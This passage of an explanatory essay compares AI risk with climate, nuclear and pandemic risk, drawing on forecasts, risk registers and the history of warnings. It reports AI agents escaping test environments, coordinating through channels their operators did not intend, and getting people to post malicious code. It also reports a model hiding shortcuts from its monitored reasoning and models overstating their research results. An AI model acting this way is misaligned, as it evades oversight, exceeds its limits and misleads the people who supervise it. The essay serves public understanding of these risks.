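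OpenAI does not say its barriers are unbreakable. EconoTimes also reported the same day that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments.

These incidents count as unrequested action, but they do not show that any model had a lasting aim of its own. At Hugging Face, people had set a hacking task and the models went beyond its intended limits. The distinction matters for prevention, though a victim may not care about it. If a model takes a task too far, its makers may be able to stop it by changing the task or tightening the limits. A model with a separate goal might try to get around those changes.

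The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out three conditions for losing control, which help to show how serious the summer's incidents were. The incidents are some evidence that models tend to undermine control, at least in tests that encourage hacking, and mistakes such as the configuration error gave them the opportunity. But there is no sign that the models could have kept people from regaining control. In September OpenAI halted the model concerned and all its frontier training.

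Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, so its reassurance is already somewhat out of date. The later incidents do not overturn the judgement, but they show that a leading company can fail to contain its own models twice in three months.

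Google's findings about its newest model are more reassuring. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. If capable models generally attacked the systems that monitor them, such tests should have revealed some cases. The result therefore counts against the view that today's models already resist oversight whenever they can. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, or about a model that behaved well because it recognised the test.

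Dragan and Popa also described an accident that shows how monitoring can become less reliable. Google's developers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Nobody had tried to teach the model to hide its shortcuts. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

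### How fast AI is improving and spreading

Today's incidents would matter less if AI were improving slowly enough for companies to correct each fault before releasing the next model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, they would match the progress of those 19 months in less than ten.

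METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. Its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, which is better evidence than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic said that publishing the material could speed up other developers.

Results were less impressive when Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do original research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models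 did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research without having good ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a researcher's time goes on writing code and running experiments and the other half on choosing what to try. If AI does the first half ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, a project takes

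0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding and experiments took no time at all, the speed could only double. It could rise much further once AI also became good at choosing what to try, which is roughly the ability that Epoch AI found lacking.

Companies also report different things about AI's role in AI development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating parts of the work. OpenAI has put its GPT-6.2 Astra model in the "High" category for AI self-improvement on its own scale, according to EconoTimes. Each company decides what to measure, so the reports may differ because of the measures used as much as because of different rates of progress.

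AI has spread quickly among individuals. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and more than a billion people now use AI. In some countries over half the population uses it, while the share in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is probably below 10 per cent. Businesses have been much slower to adopt it. A US Census Bureau survey found that 9.7 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7 per cent two years earlier. That survey is over a year old, and the share has surely risen since.

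AI developers and attackers have adopted AI faster than ordinary firms. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and attackers adopted AI agents within months. The slower pace in ordinary firms therefore offers little protection from either group.

### Which view the evidence supports

None of these findings fits only one of the views of where the danger lies. The table compares what each view led people to expect:

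| Finding | View that best predicted it | How it also fits another view |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes familiar cyberattacks faster and cheaper | AI as normal technology | The system view expects AI to strain networks that are already fragile |
| Cheating spreads among agents that rarely cheat alone | The technological system as a whole | Those who see AI as a new hazard expect training to reward work that only looks good |
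| Models get out of test environments | AI as a new hazard | If AI is normal, these are containment faults that engineers can fix |
| Gemini 4 Argon does not sabotage monitoring | AI as normal technology | A more dangerous model might also pass, by recognising the test |
| Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before | AI as a new hazard | Progress may still slow down when it depends on new ideas or real-world trials |
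| Models fail to match a human training method | AI as normal technology | The failure may last only a few model generations |

The people who held these views did not predict everything in their rows of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor originally expected advances in finding software flaws to favour defenders. The autumn's attacks count against that expectation, which they have since qualified. Proponents of the system view expected trouble from systems that each work as intended, but Vaid's agents were breaking a rule. People who put the environment first made no specific forecast about any of this, though the lack of a large measured harm from AI is consistent with their priorities.

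A finding is strong evidence for one view only if the rival view made it much less likely. In terms of odds, for a reader choosing between two views:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if AI is a new hazard ÷ chance of the finding if AI is normal)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI is a new hazard rather than a normal technology. They think escapes from test environments had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is a new hazard and a 60 per cent chance if it is normal. The escapes should raise their odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 per cent. A finding with a 20 per cent chance if AI is a new hazard and a 1 per cent chance if it is normal would instead raise the even odds to 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why the events of 2026 should have shifted people's views somewhat without settling the argument.

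An AI system would provide strong evidence of a new hazard if, in ordinary use and without being told to hack anything, it copied itself to computers its makers did not control and kept changing its methods for weeks as people tried to remove it. A tool that had merely taken its task too far would be unlikely to do that. If AI invented better training methods without human ideas, and each new model arrived sooner than the last, that would be comparable evidence about the pace of AI development.

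The strongest evidence for the system view would be a large failure, such as the collapse of a financial market or power grid, in which investigators found no attacker and found that every AI system involved had passed its own tests and followed its instructions. The obvious cause would then be the connections between those systems.

Strong evidence that AI is a normal technology would take longer to gather. Companies would have to give much more capable agents wide access to real systems for several years, and let outside auditors look for unrequested actions. If the auditors found that such actions became rarer as models improved, and that operators could always stop them quickly, it would be hard to argue that AI was an independent source of danger. Several years without reported incidents would be much weaker evidence if there were no audits, because a model that hid its unrequested actions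 would look the same as one that took none.

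## How technological and environmental risks compare

The harm from climate change is already measurable, while civilizational harm from AI is still a projection. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics lie somewhere in between.

| | Climate change | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people have measured** | Carbon dioxide, temperature, sea level, deaths in heatwaves | Warheads, test explosions, false alarms, the destruction of two cities | Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, but no engineered pandemic | Test scores, cyberattacks and escapes from test environments, but no civilizational harm |
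| **Length of record** | About 175 years of thermometer readings, and 800,000 years of air trapped in Antarctic ice | 81 years | About 50 years of genetic engineering | Four years of widely used chatbots |
| **Speed of onset** | Decades, with sudden floods and heatwaves | Minutes to hours, with famine possibly following | Weeks to months | Unknown: perhaps hours for a cyberattack, decades for gradual disempowerment |
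| **Reversibility** | Warming would slow or stop at net zero emissions, but ice sheets would take millennia to regrow | Survivors could rebuild, and soot would clear within about ten years | Immunity and vaccines can end an outbreak, but nobody can recall the pathogen | Operators can usually repair a fault, but might be unable to reverse a loss of control |
| **Who can cause the harm** | Billions of people, mainly through energy and farming | The leaders of nine states | States and skilled laboratories, perhaps small groups later | Developers, users and possibly the systems themselves |
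| **Response to countermeasures** | None | Rival governments adapt their weapons and plans | The pathogen evolves without planning, but an attacker can plan | Some systems have got round controls in tests; researchers disagree about how far this could go |

The last row affects how much people can learn from experience. A defence that stopped last year's terrorists may fail against the next group, which can try something else. If AI systems become good at getting round controls, past success in containing them will be a similarly poor guide to future success.

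The number of people who can cause a harm also affects how easy it is to forecast. Climate change has billions of contributors, which makes it hard to stop but fairly easy to project, because no single decision can double the world's emissions overnight. One leader's order could start a nuclear war, and forecasters can't predict that decision from data about warheads.

### What a record of survival can prove

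Experience can limit an estimate of natural extinction risk even though humans have never gone extinct. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Suppose that extinction has a constant yearly rate, *m*. The chance of surviving one year is then about 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is

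e^(−mT)

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−14.3), or about 1 in 1.6 million. Either humanity has been very lucky or the natural risk is lower. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would leave a 10 per cent chance of survival, so it is a less certain upper limit. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same 10 per cent test gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000.

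This method covers both known natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and those nobody has thought of, provided they are no more likely now than they used to be. Other evidence supports its results. One of the higher estimates from fossils implies that a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth only about once every six million years. However, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the calculation ignores how natural shocks might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization (Stone Age people, for example, did not depend on power grids).

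For newer dangers, the useful question is which yearly rate would still have left a 10 per cent chance of surviving until now. Rearranging the formula gives

m = ln(10) ÷ T ≈ 2.3 ÷ T

| Record of survival | Length in years | Yearly rate that leaves a 10% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% |
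| Widely used chatbots | 4 | 58% |

(The 58 per cent is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment. It corresponds to a 44 per cent chance of extinction within any one year.)

The figures for nuclear weapons and chatbots are weak upper limits, not estimates. A yearly rate of 2.8 per cent would give humanity a 94 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but 81 years of survival is too short a record to firmly exclude it. The record is also too short to distinguish between more plausible figures. Humanity would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving this long if nuclear weapons carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, and a 92 per cent chance if they carried a 1 in 10 chance.

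The calculation is even less useful for AI because the rate is unlikely to be constant. The chatbots of 2022 could not have taken over the world, so the fact that we survived them is almost no evidence that we would survive a superintelligence.

### Why survivors see a biased record

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who examines the past finds that humanity has always survived. Researchers call this an observer selection effect. It is like judging the safety of a mountain route by interviewing only the climbers who came back.

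Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias invalidates their limits on natural risk. In their simplest model, early humans must make one lucky advance, such as developing language, before they can study their own history. The chance of making it is the same every year. In this model, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however rare the advance is. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few lineages that survived long enough to make the advance would mostly have made it early, so they would have a shorter history than humans do.

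This reasoning fails if humans always take a fixed time to develop science. If nobody could do science until 200,000 years had passed, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed schedule is implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that human development could have gone faster.

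Anyone who assesses nuclear risk in 2026 must have survived the 81 years since 1945, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether such survival is evidence that the risk was low. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, survival is evidence of low risk, but 81 years of it is only weak evidence. The absence of a smaller nuclear war is better evidence, because billions of people would have survived to record one.

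### What experts estimate

Because the records are short, most estimates for new technologies are expert judgements. Ord gave the best-known set in *The Precipice* in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Ord said he meant the figures to show only the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Thorstad has criticised the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

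In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also wrote that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but sped up vaccine development, and that far more people had become aware of the dangers of AI.

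The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a more structured method in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers over four months. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts below come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute:

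| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear catastrophe above AI, putting its chance at 4 per cent, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during the discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would check a forecast for 2100 any time soon.

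The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of long-term risk, so these results give little guidance on whose long-term forecasts to trust.

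Surveys of AI researchers include more people but require less work from each. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one version of the question, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent when organisers put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the choice of respondents can change the median tenfold.

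Being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Low risk estimates from these researchers may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. But people who study those arguments full time often chose the field because they were already worried.

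For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Much of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become.

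The institute also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Experts put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 70 per cent. So superforecasters can expect serious accidents without believing that AI will destroy civilization.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies take no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

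These figures look far more alarming than those from the tournament in large part because they use a different definition. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005 without causing American society to collapse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes a similar problem with "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean something less.

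### Whether AI could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how extinction might happen instead of estimating its probability. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by working through three known dangers.

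The team thought that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and cold even if AI launched all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pandemic was a more plausible cause of extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, AI would probably need several pathogens and a way to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

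The team also concluded that people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. AI would have to get the gases produced without anyone stopping it.

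Vermeer concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to enlist people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Blocking any one of these would stop the plan, so the list is useful to anyone designing safeguards. The team did not estimate how likely an AI system is to acquire all four. It also considered only dangers that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find a route that is not on the list. The study would also count an attack that left 800,000 survivors as a failure, even though such an attack would destroy civilization.

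### Climate models and opinion surveys

The percentages that climate models and expert surveys can give for 2100 are different kinds of evidence. A climate model divides the air and oceans into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat and water move between them. Scientists can check the results against what happens. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten closely matched the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after the team allowed for wrong guesses about emissions and other influences.

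When climate models disagree, researchers can often find the cause, such as how each model treats clouds, and look for measurements that settle it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C. Forecasters argued about AI for four months without narrowing their estimates comparably.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around their figure of 21.5 per cent. The interval indicates how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts. If experts as a group are badly wrong, the true risk could lie far outside it.

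Agreement between estimates can be equally misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the question that Grace's team asked researchers. Their typical answer matched Ord's figure for AI, but the models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are not independent. People also influence one another's estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* warns that readers may anchor on Ord's numbers, and later surveys may then partly measure his influence.

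Climate science helps less in predicting the later steps towards collapse, because they depend on what governments do. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel as saying that "people are the greatest uncertainty in climate change". An estimate of the chance that warming ends civilization is therefore mostly opinion, as is a similar estimate for AI.

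### Less weight or more caution

Being unable to measure a risk is not in itself a reason to give it less weight. An absence of harm is evidence of safety only if harm would probably have appeared by now had the danger been real. A drug that a million patients have taken for twenty years without injury is probably safe. Mirror bacteria have also harmed no one, but because they do not exist, this is no more evidence of safety than the lack of injuries from a drug nobody has taken.

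There is good reason to favour remedies whose results can be measured. A city that plants shade trees and opens cool rooms can count deaths in the next heatwave and change its plans if they don't fall, whereas a laboratory that improves its AI safeguards cannot count the takeovers it has prevented. A funder might reasonably prefer the project with better feedback because the money seems more likely to work there, but that doesn't show that the project addresses the larger danger.

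The opposite argument is that deep uncertainty calls for more caution. Katzenstein quotes the economist Martin Weitzman, who studied unlikely but extreme climate outcomes: "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us." To illustrate with invented figures, suppose experts are sure that one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century. For another, they think 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 are equally plausible. The median estimate is the same for both, but the average for the uncertain hazard is about 1 in 30.

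Nearly all of that average comes from the guess of 1 in 10. If the experts had good reason to reject it, the average would fall to about 1 in 2,000. Uncertainty therefore supports caution only when there is some reason to take the high estimates seriously. For climate change, one reason is a model in which low clouds break up at about 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide, three times today's level, adding 8°C of warming. Its developers stress that it is very uncertain, but other scientists can test the mechanism. High estimates of AI risk rest on arguments about what goals AI systems might have and whether people could control them, supported so far by minor incidents.

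Even strong evidence of a risk does not settle which policy to adopt, because the remedies are uncertain too. Katzenstein points out that large experiments to cool the planet would have unforeseeable effects. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits, though less drastic precautions might keep most of them. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting potent greenhouse gases, improving monitoring for pandemics and doing more research on AI safety. The first three would make people safer even if AI never became dangerous, so they are good choices for a government that distrusts all the estimates.

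### Extinction and near-term suffering

By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Even if these are right, climate change could still cause more suffering over the next few decades. Warming can injure, starve or displace huge numbers of people but add very little to the risk of extinction, because billions would survive. A hostile superintelligence might kill everyone after years of doing no harm.

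As in Parfit's thought experiment, the importance of this difference depends on how much future people count. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) assumes that humanity could otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. Extinction would then mean the loss of 16 million billion years of life. Lowering the probability of extinction by even one in a million would save 16 billion years of life on average, far more than most health programmes could. Assuming a shorter future for humanity gives a smaller figure.

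Over the next few years, the ranking depends on whose forecast is right. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Multiplying that number by the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2030 gives a rough average toll:

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 640,000 |
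| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 8 million |

The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Five years at that rate would mean 1.25 million deaths, more than the AI average in the first two rows but much less than in the third. The climate figure excludes wars, floods and the suffering of survivors, and the AI figures exclude every disaster that kills less than a tenth of humanity.

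The closest available comparison for civilizational risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's question about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI and the rest to all other causes, including climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. AI's share falls to about 30 per cent if progress is slow.

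## Why AI was recognised as a hazard so late

Hardly any official list of hazards mentioned AI before 2023, though some experts attribute most of the risk of global catastrophe to it. Writers and scientists had been warning about machines taking control since the age of steam, but governments paid little attention until chatbots became popular, and some official bodies still leave AI off their lists.

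### Warnings from 1863 to 2014

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals because people kept improving them, and that humans would end up as dependent on machines as horses and dogs are on humans. He recommended destroying every machine, though he was a satirist and readers still disagree about how serious he was. The letter is an early version of today's argument about gradual disempowerment, because it describes humans losing power through dependence on machines rather than through a machine rebellion.

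Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned Butler in a talk in Manchester in 1951. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

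Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a more specific reason for concern in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee, and may carry them out too fast for anyone to intervene. Its makers therefore need to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. One of Wiener's examples was a program that had learned to beat its creator, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. Critics of the new-hazard view still make much the same argument.

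I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, and that one could build a better one again. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He said little about how to meet that condition, and he opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building the machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that such a machine would lead to human extinction.

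Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wider audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he argued for giving up some of this research. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly designed superintelligence among the existential risks. He made the case at length in his 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*.

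Officials did hear these warnings. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI discussed long-term fears about superintelligence and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a great many people had used a computer that could write a passable essay or a working program. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed the statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

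On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. According to Narayan's ministerial statement *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the summit also produced Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and was the first body of its kind.

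Governments officially recognised AI as a hazard at Bletchley, in the sense that they jointly acknowledged the danger. AI took longer to appear on the lists that people use to plan for disasters.

### Expert lists of global risks

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies threats to humanity, covers five risks in its 2026 report: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. Its 2015 report covered twelve and listed AI as an "emerging" risk alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology, much as Joy had grouped them. That report estimated a 0 to 10 per cent chance that AI would end civilization for good within a century, a range so wide that it showed how little the foundation knew about the risk.

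AI has therefore moved from a future danger to a current one on the foundation's list, but the danger it describes is now narrower. A general who lets software choose targets has delegated a decision that people could in principle take back, which is different from a system escaping control. Nanotechnology is no longer on the list, as one might expect after decades in which nobody built a self-replicating machine. But the 2026 report covers only five of the biggest risks, and pandemics have no chapter either, so a hazard's absence doesn't mean the foundation considers it harmless.

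AI's rank in the World Economic Forum's survey hardly changed during two years of very rapid progress in the technology. In the 2024 edition, respondents ranked it 29th among risks over the next two years and sixth over the next ten. In the 2026 edition, they ranked it 30th and fifth. Rankings can change quickly in response to news. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which governments use trade and finance as weapons, rose eight places in a single year to become the top risk over two years. Respondents saw AI throughout as a serious problem, but mainly for the longer term.

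### The British register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) covers 89 acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response, and none is an AI risk. The foreword mentions AI as a technology that brings both opportunities and risks. The government treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that gradually wears down society, and left such risks to a separate process.

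To add an acute risk to the register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely the scenario is, over two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural events, and how badly it would affect seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services.

A five-year limit does not rule out most AI disasters. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.8 per cent in any five-year period, which falls in the register's "0.2 to 1 per cent" band. The superforecasters' 2.13 per cent comes to about 0.14 per cent, which falls in the lowest band, "below 0.2 per cent". A scenario is harder to supply than a likelihood, because officials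 can estimate how many homes a flood will put under water and for how long, but nobody can yet make similar estimates for a loss of control of AI.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including AI and climate change. It uses evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk affects another, because officials thought the usual estimates of probability and impact work poorly for challenges this broad and lasting. The map for AI links it to organised crime, fraud, cyber attacks, disinformation and the design of biological weapons. So officials saw AI largely as an amplifier of other risks, though they also named harms that AI causes by itself, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Their future scenarios include an AI arms race between countries but not a loss of control over AI.

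In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would cover loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would. He pointed out that the government already classed AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control. One part of the government had thus recognised a hazard that was still missing from the register that hospitals, councils and power companies plan from.

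The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July, with 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Seven risks are new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). They include cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the CrowdStrike outage. None of the additions the government described is an AI system acting without instructions. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic-resistant infections, but it requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks such as AI could make that risk worse.

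The attack on Hugging Face became public that month, along with other cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. The government's language soon changed. On 7 September Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that hundreds of agents in one incident had coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended. In some cases agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by putting malicious code online. The AI Security Institute also investigated an incident of its own and published an account of it.

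Narayan said that every incident arose in testing or development, and that some agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. He said that good existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents, but also that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in force where they were. If both statements are right, the required standards were well below good practice. The government committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and to a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents.

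On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went further and named loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities. It said the government would consider stronger protections in its cyber security bill and look at ways for organisations to report near misses, as airlines do. Officials were also working out how to respond to an incident that spreads faster and further than the emergencies they had planned for. The government was now preparing for a hazard that had no reported entry in the register it had published three months earlier.

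### The United Nations list

The UN disaster office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council publish the broadest list of hazards. *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) lists 281, from snakebite and hail to meteorite impacts, and a preliminary version, *Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), listed 282. The 2025 revision added tunnel failure, space debris and rain, but the list has no entry for AI among either its technological or its societal hazards.

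The experts who drew up the original list in 2020 included a hazard only if it met three criteria:

- It can affect a community.
- It has a place and a duration that people can measure.
- People can take measures both before and after it strikes.

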